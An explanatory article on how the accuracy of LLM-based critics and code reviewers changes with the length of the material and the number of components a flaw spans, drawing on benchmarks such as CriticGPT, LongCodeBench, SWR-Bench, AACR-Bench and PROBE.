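# How AI Critics' Accuracy Changes with the Length and Interdependence of What They Check

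## What is an AI critic, and what makes an artifact hard for it to check?

An AI critic is an AI system used to find flaws in work by a person or an AI. Most critics today are large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text and can read and comment on documents. The work under review, the *artifact*, may be a proposed change to a program, a whole code repository, a mathematical proof, a specification, or a formal model of some part of the world. An artifact consists of *components*, parts that a reader can examine separately, such as functions and files in code, lemmas in a proof, or submodels in a formal model.

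Critics are in demand because AI systems now write code faster than people can read it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues reported in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that by October 2025 OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes from outside the company each day. A critic that does well on a page of code may do badly on a hundred files, for more than one reason.

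### CriticGPT

CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-4 in 2024, set the pattern for AI critics. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained the model to read a question and an answer, usually a short program, and write a critique that quoted passages from the answer and commented on what was wrong in each. One question asked for a Python function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`. The answer checked whether the file's path began with that string. CriticGPT objected that a user could get past the check by giving another directory a similar name. A file in `/safedir2`, for example, would pass.

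To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had just caught it in review. To keep the bugs from being too easy, the contractors also tried to confirm that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They then rated competing critiques, and the researchers trained the model to produce the kind of critiques that people rated highly. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors paid to review the same kind of code. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to how short the human reviews were, and secondarily to missing domain knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

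The paper acknowledges that its result covers a narrow range of work. The code snippets were "typically quite short", the critic could not handle several files or navigate a repository, and the researchers had not investigated bugs spread across many lines of a program. OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), described the work as dealing with errors that a reader can point out in one place, and left "dispersed errors" for later. It lists long work and dispersed errors as separate limitations, which is right because a short program can contain a dispersed error and a very long one can contain an error on a single line. By the end of 2025, Trębacz and colleagues had described CriticGPT as a design for simpler tasks, unsuitable for practical deployment. Their own reviewer could open the whole repository and run the code.

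### Recall, precision and the reference set

Researchers score a critic against a list of known flaws, called the *reference set*. *Recall* is the share of flaws on the list that the critic reports. *Precision* is the share of the critic's reports that match a flaw on the list or that someone confirms as real in another way. Suppose the list has 10 flaws and the critic files 20 reports, 6 of which each match a different flaw on the list. Its recall is 6/10, or 60%, and its precision against the list is 6/20, or 30%.

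Neither figure means much alone, because a critic that objected to every line would miss nothing and still be useless. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many.

The list is almost never complete, so precision measured against it is a lower bound, because a report of a real flaw counts as a false alarm if the list lacks that flaw. In the example, 14 reports matched nothing on the list. If an expert found that 7 of them described real flaws, the critic would have been right in 13 of its 20 reports, and its true precision would be 65%.

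The bound can be far below the true value. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) took 20 code repositories as they stood at the start of 2025 and used as its reference set the 2,457 bugs in them that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. From the rate of fixing, the researchers estimated that 5,200 to 9,400 of the original bugs would be gone after five to ten years. A perfect critic that reported exactly those bugs would have a precision of only 26–47% against the 18-month list. A panel of AI judges examined reports that matched nothing on the list and confirmed 84% as real bugs. A human grader who did not know the panel's verdicts agreed with it on 93% of the findings on which both reached a conclusion.

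Other kinds of critique have the same problem, though not always to the same degree. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for limitations a scientific paper does not state. Its developers sorted 100 unmatched outputs by hand and judged 27% to be genuine limitations that no reviewer had recorded and 13% to be factually wrong. They were grading their own system, and they acknowledge the bias, but the results still suggest that an unmatched report is not necessarily false.

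The lower bound needs two qualifications. First, the reference list may contain mistakes, and a report that matches one is wrongly counted as a success. Paina and colleagues checked 100 of their reference bugs by hand and rejected 12. Second, the bound applies only to precision. If the artifact in the example contained 40 flaws and the critic found 13 of them, its true recall would be about 33%, not 60%. With other numbers, true recall could just as easily be higher than measured recall. *SWE-Test* (2026) makes this point about security flaws, where nobody can know the full set and recall on the known flaws cannot be taken as coverage of the rest.

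Researchers can get around part of this problem by planting errors themselves, so that they know what the critic should find. This lets them measure recall on the planted errors, but not precision. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) explains that a comment on an unaltered passage may point to a real problem that was already there or to an imaginary one, and only an expert can tell which. If an LLM planted the errors, they may also tend to be the kind that LLMs notice easily, and the recall figure will then make the critic look better than it is.

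### Length, span and search

Calling an artifact "large" conflates several difficulties. The artifact may be long, a flaw may be visible only when several parts are read together, or the critic may never look where the flaw is.

*Length* is the amount of material in the artifact, in lines, proof steps or tokens (the fragments of words that language models process). Take this function:

```python
def is_adult(age):
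    """True for anyone aged 18 or over."""
    return age > 18
```

The function wrongly returns False for an eighteen-year-old because the comparison should be `>=`. A reader can see the error from these three lines alone, even if they sit in a 5,000-line file. This is a *local flaw*, one that a reader can see inside a single component. Agents seem especially likely to report such flaws. Paina and colleagues found that wrong arithmetic and wrong comparisons made up 19% of the bugs that agents reported and 10% of those that maintainers fixed.

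Surrounding text may hurt a model's performance even after the model has found the relevant lines. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding, and found that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant.

*Span* is the smallest number of components that someone must read together to see a given flaw. A local flaw has a span of one. The flaw in the next example has a span of two:

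```python
# thrusters.py
def burn_impulse(burn):
    """Impulse of one burn, in pound-seconds."""
    return burn.thrust_lbf * burn.seconds

# trajectory.py
def velocity_change(burn, mass_kg):
    """Change in speed, in metres per second."""
    return burn_impulse(burn) / mass_kg
```

Each function is reasonable alone, but the first returns the impulse in pound-seconds, and the second needs it in newton-seconds to give metres per second. The answer is therefore too small by a factor of about 4.45. This is a *cross-component flaw*, and the code containing it is fewer than ten lines long.

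NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss of the spacecraft to an error of this kind. A ground program wrote thruster data to a file in pound-seconds, while the people modelling the trajectory assumed newton-seconds. Small errors built up over the nine-month flight, and the craft reached Mars about 170 kilometres lower than planned. The interface documents required metric units, so a reviewer could have caught the mistake by comparing the program with those documents, without opening the trajectory software. Span depends partly on what the builders wrote down and where. Here it is two whether the reviewer compares the program with the documents or with the trajectory software, but it would have been one if the program's own file had stated the required unit.

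"Span" is not a standard term. Program analysts instead distinguish between intra-procedural analysis, which examines one function at a time, and inter-procedural analysis, which examines the whole system. If span is counted in functions, much security review has a span above one. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) examined functions from the most popular vulnerability-detection datasets and concluded that, for more than 90% of them, the function alone was not enough to decide whether it made the program vulnerable. One example function divides by a number that its caller supplies and crashes if that number is zero. Whether any caller can supply a zero depends on the rest of the program. A critic might reasonably flag the missing check anyway, and *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) treats such findings as "potential"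 vulnerabilities, which may or may not be real depending on the surrounding code.

Few datasets record span directly, but some, such as *VulnGym* (2026), come close. *VulnGym* stores each flaw as an ordered path through the program, with a file location and a piece of code for every step. Counting the separate functions on the path gives a rough estimate of span, which is probably too high because a reader may not need every step to see what is wrong.

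*Search* is the work of deciding where to look. Someone who asks a critic whether `is_adult` is correct has already done the search, while someone who asks for the bugs in 100,000 lines leaves all of it to the critic. Paina and colleagues varied how much of the search they left to two models. With a single session for each repository, each model filed fewer than 100 reports across all 20 repositories and found under 1% of the reference bugs. The researchers then divided the files into 740 small groups and gave each group its own session, with background notes on the project, and recall rose to nearly 8% for both models. Every session could still open the whole repository, so length and span had not changed. Spending rose from $94 to $421 for one model and from $1 to $15 for the other, so some of the gain must come from extra effort. But most of the bugs found in the second setup were already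 within the models' ability.

Search also quickly gets harder as span rises. Among *n* components there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A repository of 1,000 functions has 1,000 places for a local flaw, 499,500 pairs for a flaw of span two, and about 166 million triples for a flaw of span three. Most of these combinations are irrelevant because their functions never affect one another, and a call graph (a map of which function calls which) rules out a large share of them. But a call graph can also rule out combinations that matter. The two programs in the Mars case exchanged data through a file, a link that an ordinary call graph would omit.

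### Guaranteed safe AI

These difficulties affect safety proposals that rely on formal proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system by three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Because the proof is relative to the world model, an error in the model can make an action unsafe even though it was proven safe. If the model of a chemical plant omits the fact that a certain valve can stick, a verifier may correctly prove that an action is safe, and the tank may still burst. According to the paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at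 each of *n* steps, a policy that the verifier has proven safe will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that guarantee falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. The calculation also requires a trustworthy value for ε, which nobody can supply while the model contains flaws that its reviewers, human or AI, have failed to notice.

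## Does length alone make critics miss errors?

Length alone can make a model less accurate, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models. Isolating the effect requires keeping the flaw or task the same and lengthening only the surrounding text. Many long-context benchmarks do not do this. *LoCoBench* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 8,000 software tasks with inputs of 10,000 to a million tokens, but the tasks get harder as the inputs grow, so a lower score on longer inputs could be due to either length or difficulty.

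*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* comes closer to testing the effect of length alone, by taking short problems that models usually solve and inserting up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the material and the question. On 1,000 multiple-choice problems padded this way, Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) could still recite the original text word for word in 970 cases, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was 30,000 blank spaces. GPT-4o (May 2024) lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on multiple choice, while Claude 3.5 (June 2024) lost 6 points on the mathematics and 67.6 on the multiple choice. None of these tasks involved finding an error, so the results show only that length can weaken reasoning that a critic would also need.

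### Why extra text might hurt

One proposed cause is the way a language model divides its attention. As it produces each new token, the model gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Suppose that one relevant token has a score of *s* and that *n* filler tokens each have a score of zero. The relevant token's weight is then

*e*<sup>*s*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*s*</sup> + *n*).

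If *s* is 8, the weight is about 75% among 1,000 filler tokens and about 9% among 30,000. Raising *s* to 11.4 would bring the weight among 30,000 back to 75%, so a model can compensate if it has learned to score relevant tokens more highly in long inputs. Real models repeat this calculation many times in parallel, and the example shows only the direction of the problem.

Diluted attention cannot be the full explanation. In one version of the padding experiment, the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler, and accuracy fell about as much as before. The only remaining difference from the short problem was the distance between the material and the question. But distance cannot explain everything either, because accuracy also fell when they moved the material to just before the question.

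Another proposed cause is the error's position in the text. In 2023 Liu and colleagues found that models answering questions from a set of documents did worse when the relevant document was in the middle of the input, an effect now known as "lost in the middle". If critics behave the same way, they will miss an error halfway through a long report more often than the same error on its first page.

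Real text can also mislead a model in ways that blank spaces cannot. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) describes a model that fixed a bug with a small, correct patch when given only the faulty file, but attempted a speculative redesign when given more of the codebase.

If length is the problem, one remedy is to shorten the input. In the padding study, GPT-4o's results on a long-context benchmark improved by up to 4% when it was asked to copy out the relevant passages first and then answer from those. This would be harder for a critic, which often cannot tell which passages are relevant until it has found the flaw.

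### Errors in long answers and financial documents

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answers of different lengths and tested whether AI judges preferred the sound version. The judges were reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. For each of 100 instructions, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 (2025) write answers at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two copies of each answer, inserting a false statement or a harmful phrase into one and a correct or harmless counterpart at the same place in the other. Each answer had one insertion point per 1,000 tokens, and the total of 7,200 pairs is consistent with each pair testing a single point.

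The researchers ran this test on two judges. One was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a generative judge, which writes its verdict as text. The other was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024, a sequence classifier, which reads an answer and outputs a single number. GPT-4o was most accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as answers grew longer. It also did worse when the error was in the middle than when it was near either end. The classifier was less affected by length, but it caught errors near the end more often than earlier ones. Huang and colleagues suggest this comes from its training, in which the two texts in a pair often begin identically and differ only later.

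One model of each type is too few to show that classifiers in general handle length better. GPT-4o was also a weak generative judge. It scored 60.9% in the benchmark's main ranking, which used ordinary answers without planted errors, and came last of the 22 models listed. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which are also generative, scored over 74%, about as high as the best classifier. On mathematical reasoning, most classifiers reached only around 70%, while the best generative judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025), reached 90.2%. A critic that has to explain what is wrong also needs to be generative, because it has to write text.

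Huang and colleagues also trained classifiers and generative judges on texts of different lengths. The classifiers performed about equally well regardless of length, but the generative judges tended to do better after training on longer texts. Some of the generative judges' weakness on long answers may therefore come from a lack of long training examples, which developers could supply.

Choosing the copy without an error is easier than reviewing a document, because the judge doesn't have to locate the error. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the harder task. GPT-4o inserted errors into 973 financial documents, most of them in Chinese, and experts discarded the unsuitable errors, leaving 4,123. A model had to quote each faulty sentence and name the type of error.

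The researchers then divided each document into a beginning, a middle and an end. Six of the nine models they compared scored lowest in the middle. Qwen3-14B (April 2025) scored 22.7% at the beginning, 13.1% in the middle and 20.6% at the end. But the same model improved steadily from beginning to end when its step-by-step reasoning was switched off, and GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) did best in the middle. The researchers compare the pattern to people's tendency to remember the start and end of a list. Their data do not show the cause, because they did not test the same error in different places, and the errors in the middle may simply have been harder to find.

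Their result on length is more dramatic but harder to interpret. The best models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from about 40% to about 17% as typical document length rose from 2,500 to 50,200 words. But the long documents, which included company bylaws and share prospectuses, were of different kinds from the short ones. To make the benchmark harder, the researchers also created some errors from paragraphs that were originally far apart, so span varied as well as length.

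### Bugs in long code

*Bug in the Code Stack* (Lee, Sharma and Hu, 2024) was an early test of whether models can find an error planted in code. The researchers stacked unrelated Python samples into files of 500 to 16,000 tokens, inserted one syntax error, such as a missing colon, and asked models for its line number and type. The error was local, and the rest of the file was irrelevant to it. Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) fell from 84% accuracy on the shortest files to 18% on the longest. GPT-4o fell only from 82% to 74%, a difference that could be chance, since the researchers describe just 25 trials per model at each length. Many models did worse when the error was near the middle of the file. The test is now mainly of historical interest, because its models are old and ordinary programming tools catch such errors instantly.

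Later studies of long code have more often tested whether models can fix bugs than whether they can find them. A model asked to fix a bug receives a report describing the symptom, so it knows that something is wrong and has a clue about where to look. A critic receives no such report, but it does not have to write a working patch. A model may therefore understand a bug but fail the test because its patch gives the wrong line number, or it may fix a reported bug that it would have missed as a critic.

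Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues (2025), in *LongCodeBench*, gave models a real bug report, the files that needed changing, and enough random files from the same repository to reach a chosen length. Each length had its own set of 100 bugs. The percentage that each model fixed was:

| Model | 32K tokens | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
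| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 11 | 6 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Claude's fall from 29% to 3% is the benchmark's best-known result. Each length used different bugs, so the longer sets might have been harder for reasons other than length. But Gemini fixed about the same share of bugs in each of the four sets on which Claude declined, which makes this less likely up to 256,000 tokens. Claude's last drop, from 15% to 3%, may also have another cause. Rando and colleagues list the model's maximum input as 256,000 tokens, but Lee and colleagues list it as 200,000. If the lower figure is right, some of the longest inputs may not have fit. The drop from 29% to 15% occurred at lengths well within either limit.

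Long inputs reduced accuracy much less when models answered multiple-choice questions about a repository. GPT-4.1 answered 72.6% correctly at 32,000 tokens and 80% at a million, although it could fix almost no bugs at any length. The questions came from different repositories at each length, so the rise does not mean that extra text helped. But a model can evidently extract facts from a very long input and still be unable to fix a bug in it.

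Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, compared agents that read code piece by piece with models that received a long input all at once. As an agent, GPT-5-nano (August 2025) opened files with shell commands and fixed 31% of 100 real bugs, in sessions that generally stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. When the researchers instead gave it 64,000 tokens that included every file it needed and asked for a patch in a single reply, it fixed none. Qwen3-Coder-30B (July 2025) fixed 7% in the same test.

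Raju and colleagues conclude that long inputs exceeded the models' capacity to reason about code, but their two conditions differed in more than length. An agent can run the program and correct a bad edit, which a model that replies only once cannot do. Many of the failed patches had wrong line numbers or referred to files that did not exist, and these errors are weak evidence of whether the model understood the bug. A single-reply test with short inputs would show how much of the gap comes from length. The agents' failed sessions tended to be longer than their successful ones, but the researchers acknowledge that harder bugs may take more work.

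### Has the effect shrunk?

The effect of length has probably shrunk for the strongest models at moderate lengths. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a model's *effective context length* as the largest input at which it meets a chosen reliability standard on a given kind of work. On the *LongCodeBench* repairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance was already declining at 64,000 tokens, while that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released nine months later, held steady up to 256,000. But the models come from different companies, and Gemini's performance also declined on longer inputs.

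More recent agents still do worse on longer material. *WitnessGym* (2026) asked agents to write a test that exposes a bug, which was a reversed condition in every case. When the bug involved a long stretch of program execution instead of a short one, the success rate of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 (2026) fell from 80% to 52%, and that of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) fell by 36 points. However, the longer cases also required the agents to reconstruct more intermediate states and dependencies, so length may not be the main cause. The planted-error tests in prose and code separate length from these other demands better, but they used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether the newest critics still miss errors in the middle of long material.

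### What length cannot explain

Models also miss errors in short inputs. GPT-4o missed 18% of the syntax errors in Lee and colleagues' 500-token files, even though there was hardly any surrounding text. In one set of short formal-style proofs, which a later section describes, proof length made little difference to how well critics checked them.

Longer work usually has more dependencies, so an experiment that lets both vary together can attribute the effect of one to the other. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested how well models derive conclusions from facts and rules written in Prolog, a logic programming language. In the original problems, the input contained only what the proof needed, so deeper proofs had longer inputs (a correlation of 0.97). A statistical model attributed nearly all of the decline in accuracy to length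 (a coefficient of −1.48) and almost none to proof depth (−0.15, not statistically significant). When the study gave shallow and deep problems the same input, which removed the correlation, length and depth both reduced accuracy, by comparable amounts (−0.54 and −0.36).

Coding agents show a similar pattern. *ProgramDistill* (2026) gave nine models repair tasks in which later repairs depended on earlier ones. From the shallowest tasks to the deepest, the average score fell from 83.4% to 23.1%, while the typical input at each step grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. Most of that growth came in the first half of the range, but scores kept falling afterward. Even among runs with inputs of similar size, the agents did worse when they had to combine more dependent repairs.

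## Does a code reviewer do better when it sees more of the codebase?

Seeing more of the codebase often helps an AI reviewer a little, but sometimes makes its reviews worse. A reviewer usually starts from a *diff*, a list of the lines that a proposed change adds and removes. It cannot detect a flaw that depends on unchanged code elsewhere if it sees only the diff. But if it is given the whole repository, it has to find the few lines that matter, and the length of the input alone can reduce its accuracy. Developers of review tools therefore supply a few selected pieces of code with the diff, or let the reviewer search for them.

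### A renamed field

Suppose a programmer renames a field in a Python class:

```diff
  # accounts.py
  class Customer:
      def __init__(self, name, email):
          self.name = name
-         self.email = email
+         self.contact_email = email
```

Another file, which the change does not touch, still uses the old name:

```python
# billing.py
def send_invoice(customer, invoice):
    send_mail(customer.email, invoice.as_text())
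```

The program will now crash when it tries to send an invoice. A Go compiler would catch the equivalent mistake, but Python raises an error only when the line runs. The flaw has a span of two, and whether a reviewer can see it depends on what else the reviewer is given with the diff.

A reviewer that sees only the diff can warn that other code may still use `email`, but it cannot tell whether any does. If the programmer had updated every use, the same warning would be a false alarm. Seeing *neighbouring code*, such as the rest of the function or class, doesn't help, because the broken line is in another file.

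*Program navigation* follows the links between names, as a code editor does when it jumps to a definition or lists every use of a function. After `email` is renamed to `contact_email`, a list of the places that use the new name will omit `billing.py`, which still uses the old one. To find that file, the tool would have to look up `email` in the version before the change or search the text for it. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule that triggers a search for the old name when a type is renamed.

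*Similarity retrieval* adds code that resembles the changed lines. It might return `billing.py` or a `Supplier` class that also stores an email address. The version that Sun and colleagues built could not return `billing.py`, because it searches only the other files that the programmer modified in the same commit (a saved set of changes). An agent with access to the repository can find the broken line if it searches for `.email`.

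### How much selected context helps

Sun and colleagues tested these kinds of context on 1,438 changes to Go programs, each at most 20 lines long. DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) listed every problem it could find in a change, and a second model edited the code in response to each comment. A review counted as a success if at least one comment led to exactly the edit the programmer eventually made.

| Context added to the diff | Average lines added | Comments per change | Success rate |
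|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1 | 21.8% |
| Random code from the same commit | 149 | 3.9 | 23.0% |
| Neighbouring code | 67 | 3.7 | 23.6% |
| Program navigation | 81 | 3.7 | 23.7% |
| Similar code | 83 | 3.9 | 24.0% |
| Neighbouring and similar code | 149 | 4.1 | 25.6% |
| All three | 216 | 4.3 | 24.9% |

The best combination added 3.8 percentage points, a larger gain than it may seem, because even the human reviewers' comments led to the right edit only 36.1% of the time. But random code produced about a third of the gain, and some of that code may have been relevant because it came from files the programmer had changed for the same task. The model also wrote more comments when it had more to read, which gave it more chances to match.

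Adding program navigation to the best combination lowered the success rate slightly, by about ten changes out of 1,438. In one of these changes, a function call in code for encrypted (TLS) traffic passed the label "http" instead of "tls". The model caught the mistake when it could compare the line with similar code, but missed it when it also had the results of program navigation.

When the researchers merged the comments from the best combination with those the model wrote from the diff alone, the success rate rose to 28.0%, with 7.2 comments per change. Context had apparently made the model overlook some problems it could find from the diff alone. Some of this gain may come from reviewing each change twice. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash review the same changes ten times and merge its reports, and recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4% without additional context.

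Two other studies found no consistent benefit from larger selections. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on C++ changes that had caused financial losses at the video company Kuaishou. The smaller selection traced assigned variables through the surrounding function. The larger one also traced the values that the code reads and included the signatures of the functions it calls. The reported percentages imply 45 test cases. Without a final filtering step, two models found one more bug with the larger selection, two found two or three fewer, and one found the same number. These differences are too small to favour either selection.

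Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, tested eight models on 350 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review). Given the diff and a short summary, the models found 15–31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse as the prompt included more detail about how the code runs and about its tests. Kumar attributes this to diluted attention, but the prompts grew only from about 2,000 tokens to 2,500, a small increase for a modern model. Even the longest prompt contained very little of the repository, so the experiment tests the effect of those particular additions more than the effect of access to the codebase.

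### Issues that need the rest of the repository

An average over all issues can hide a benefit for those that need more context. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels 1,505 issues in 200 pull requests, across ten programming languages, by how much a reviewer needs to see. Of these, 754 need only the changed passage, 518 need the whole file, and 233 need something from the wider repository.

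Without added code, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) found 51% of the issues in the first group, 44% in the second and 43% in the third. Qwen3-Coder-480B (July 2025) fell further, from 34% to 23% to 18%. The researchers then gave the models three pieces of code from the repository, chosen by a model that compares texts by meaning. Recall on the repository-level issues rose by at most 2.1 points for two of the five models and fell by 1.3 to 3.9 points for the other three. Three pieces are few, and they may not have included the relevant code.

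Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 found 43% of the issues that supposedly required the repository without seeing it. This may be partly because the group includes issues that require only the pull request's title and description, which every model received. A model can also guess at a problem that it cannot confirm, as with the renamed field. The list may also favour the models, because all five models tested were among the LLMs that proposed 1,114 of its 1,505 issues, which engineers then confirmed.

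### Letting the reviewer search

An agent can look up whatever code it needs, which should solve the problem of choosing context in advance. The benefit of searching is hard to measure, though, because agents also differ from other reviewers in how much they report. When Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an agent, it wrote about one-nineteenth as many comments. Its precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, but its recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%. The agent may have seen many of the issues it left out and judged them not worth reporting. The tradeoff was much worse for GPT-5.2, whose recall fell from 47.1% to 3.0% while its precision rose only from 7.0% to 9.9%.

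Zhang and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that agents, unlike the other reviewers, do better on issues that need more context. GPT-5.2's recall was 3.2% on issues visible in the changed passage and 3.5% on repository-level ones. Claude's recall on each of the three groups of issues is higher than its overall recall, which is impossible if the figures come from the same run.

Zeng and colleagues also compared a simple prompt containing the diff with an agent that could explore the repository. Their benchmark contains 1,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects, half with known issues and half without. The agent's results moved in opposite directions for the two models that they tested both ways:

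| Model and method | Recall | Precision | Comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, diff | 21.3% | 8.0% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, agent | 19.1% | 9.9% | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, diff | 14.3% | 9.9% | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agent | 22.7% | 8.3% | 2.6 |

In both cases, recall rose and fell with the number of comments. A better prompt helped more than access to the repository. With PR-Review, a tool that combines the commits into one diff and asks for a structured report, Gemini reached 23.2% recall and 16.7% precision without search. These are early-2025 models, and later ones may use search better.

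Review agents also leave much of the available material unread. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) gave reviewers that already had the repository a full record of how an AI agent had written the change. They retrieved only about 10% of the record's text, and average recall rose from 23.0% to 25.9%. Recall improved in four of the six combinations of coding model and review tool. In the other two, both with code by GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell by about a percentage point or less.

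### Larger changes

The change under review can also be large. Zeng and colleagues broke recall down by the number of known issues in a pull request, but not by the number of files changed. With PR-Review and Gemini 2.5 Pro, recall fell from 38% for pull requests with one issue to 12% for those with four and 9% for those with five or more.

The reviewer found roughly the same number of issues per pull request, on average, whether there was one to find or four, so its recall fell as the number of issues grew. Multiplying recall by the number of issues gives about 0.4 found per pull request when there is one, and about 0.5 when there are two, three or four. The reviewer may stop after one or two comments. That would be a simpler explanation than the reviewer getting lost in complicated changes, and it would also help explain why repeated reviews find so much more.

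*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports that performance declines steeply as diffs get larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) had an F1 score of 0.66 on diffs of under 10 lines and 0.04 on those of over 150. But almost all the small diffs contained planted bugs, while the large ones were real changes, so the decline could come from the kind of bug instead of the size of the diff.

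### Rejecting correct code

False alarms are sometimes due to missing context. Zeng and colleagues examined 100 of them and attributed 48% to not understanding the surrounding code and 13% to not knowing a project's conventions. But a reviewer can also fail to use code it has. In one case, the reviewer warned that a value might have the wrong type, although the same commit explicitly created it with the right one.

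*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested models on short, self-contained functions, which largely removed missing context as an explanation for their errors. Each model had to decide whether a complete function met a written requirement. Every task had a correct version and a buggy one. The simplest prompt asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no.

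With the longer prompts, GPT-4o rejected far more correct functions and slightly more buggy ones. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, it rejected 26% of the correct functions with the first prompt, 59% with the second and 73% with the third. The share of buggy functions that it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. If 100 of 1,000 functions contained bugs, GPT-4o would flag about 98 buggy functions and 236 correct ones with the first prompt, for a precision of 29%. With the third, it would flag all 100 buggy functions but also about 659 correct ones, and precision would fall to 13%.

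Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for correct functions rose less, from 26% to 36%. When a small Mistral model had to explain its verdicts, it instead rejected fewer correct functions and accepted more buggy ones. The prompts requested the verdict before the explanation, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model reasons before deciding. PR-Review's success also suggests that a detailed prompt can reduce false alarms, depending on its instructions.

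Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave for rejecting correct code. Almost half were claims that the logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would fail, and 14% were based on a requirement that was not in the task. Some of the objections may have been fair, since a written requirement can have more than one valid reading, as the researchers acknowledge.

A second check can remove false alarms, but it may also remove real findings. Lu and colleagues had a model re-examine each comment before developers saw it. With Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) and the smaller selection of code, the false alarm rate fell from 88% to 75%, but the number of serious bugs found fell from 14 to 9.

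Jin and Chen instead ran the original function and the model's proposed fix on a set of tests, and generally overturned the rejection if the original passed. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 71% to 23%, while the share of buggy functions it accepted rose only from zero to 1.8%. The tests included the benchmark's own, which the correct functions were already known to pass, so the method would probably work less well on an ordinary project. Tests would also expose the renamed field, but only if one of them called `send_invoice`.

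## How many of a whole repository's bugs do AI agents find?

*PROBE* is the first benchmark to measure how many ordinary bugs AI agents find in whole repositories. The best agent found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers went on to fix, and most agents found far fewer. Agents auditing a whole repository don't have a list of changed lines to narrow their search, as reviewers of a pull request do, and the 20 repositories that Paina and colleagues chose for the benchmark averaged 57,000 lines each.

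### Building the reference set

The researchers built the list of known bugs from the 13,254 commits made between 1 January 2025 and 1 July 2026 to the 20 projects, which are written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They used fixed rules and a language model to identify 4,296 commits that corrected a bug and to extract 4,763 separate bugs from them.

Many of these bugs came from code that did not exist in January 2025. The researchers traced the lines each fix changed back to the January 2025 code and dropped 1,418 bugs they could not place there. An agent with access to the project's history then checked whether each remaining bug was already present, which removed another 844. Merging duplicates left 2,457.

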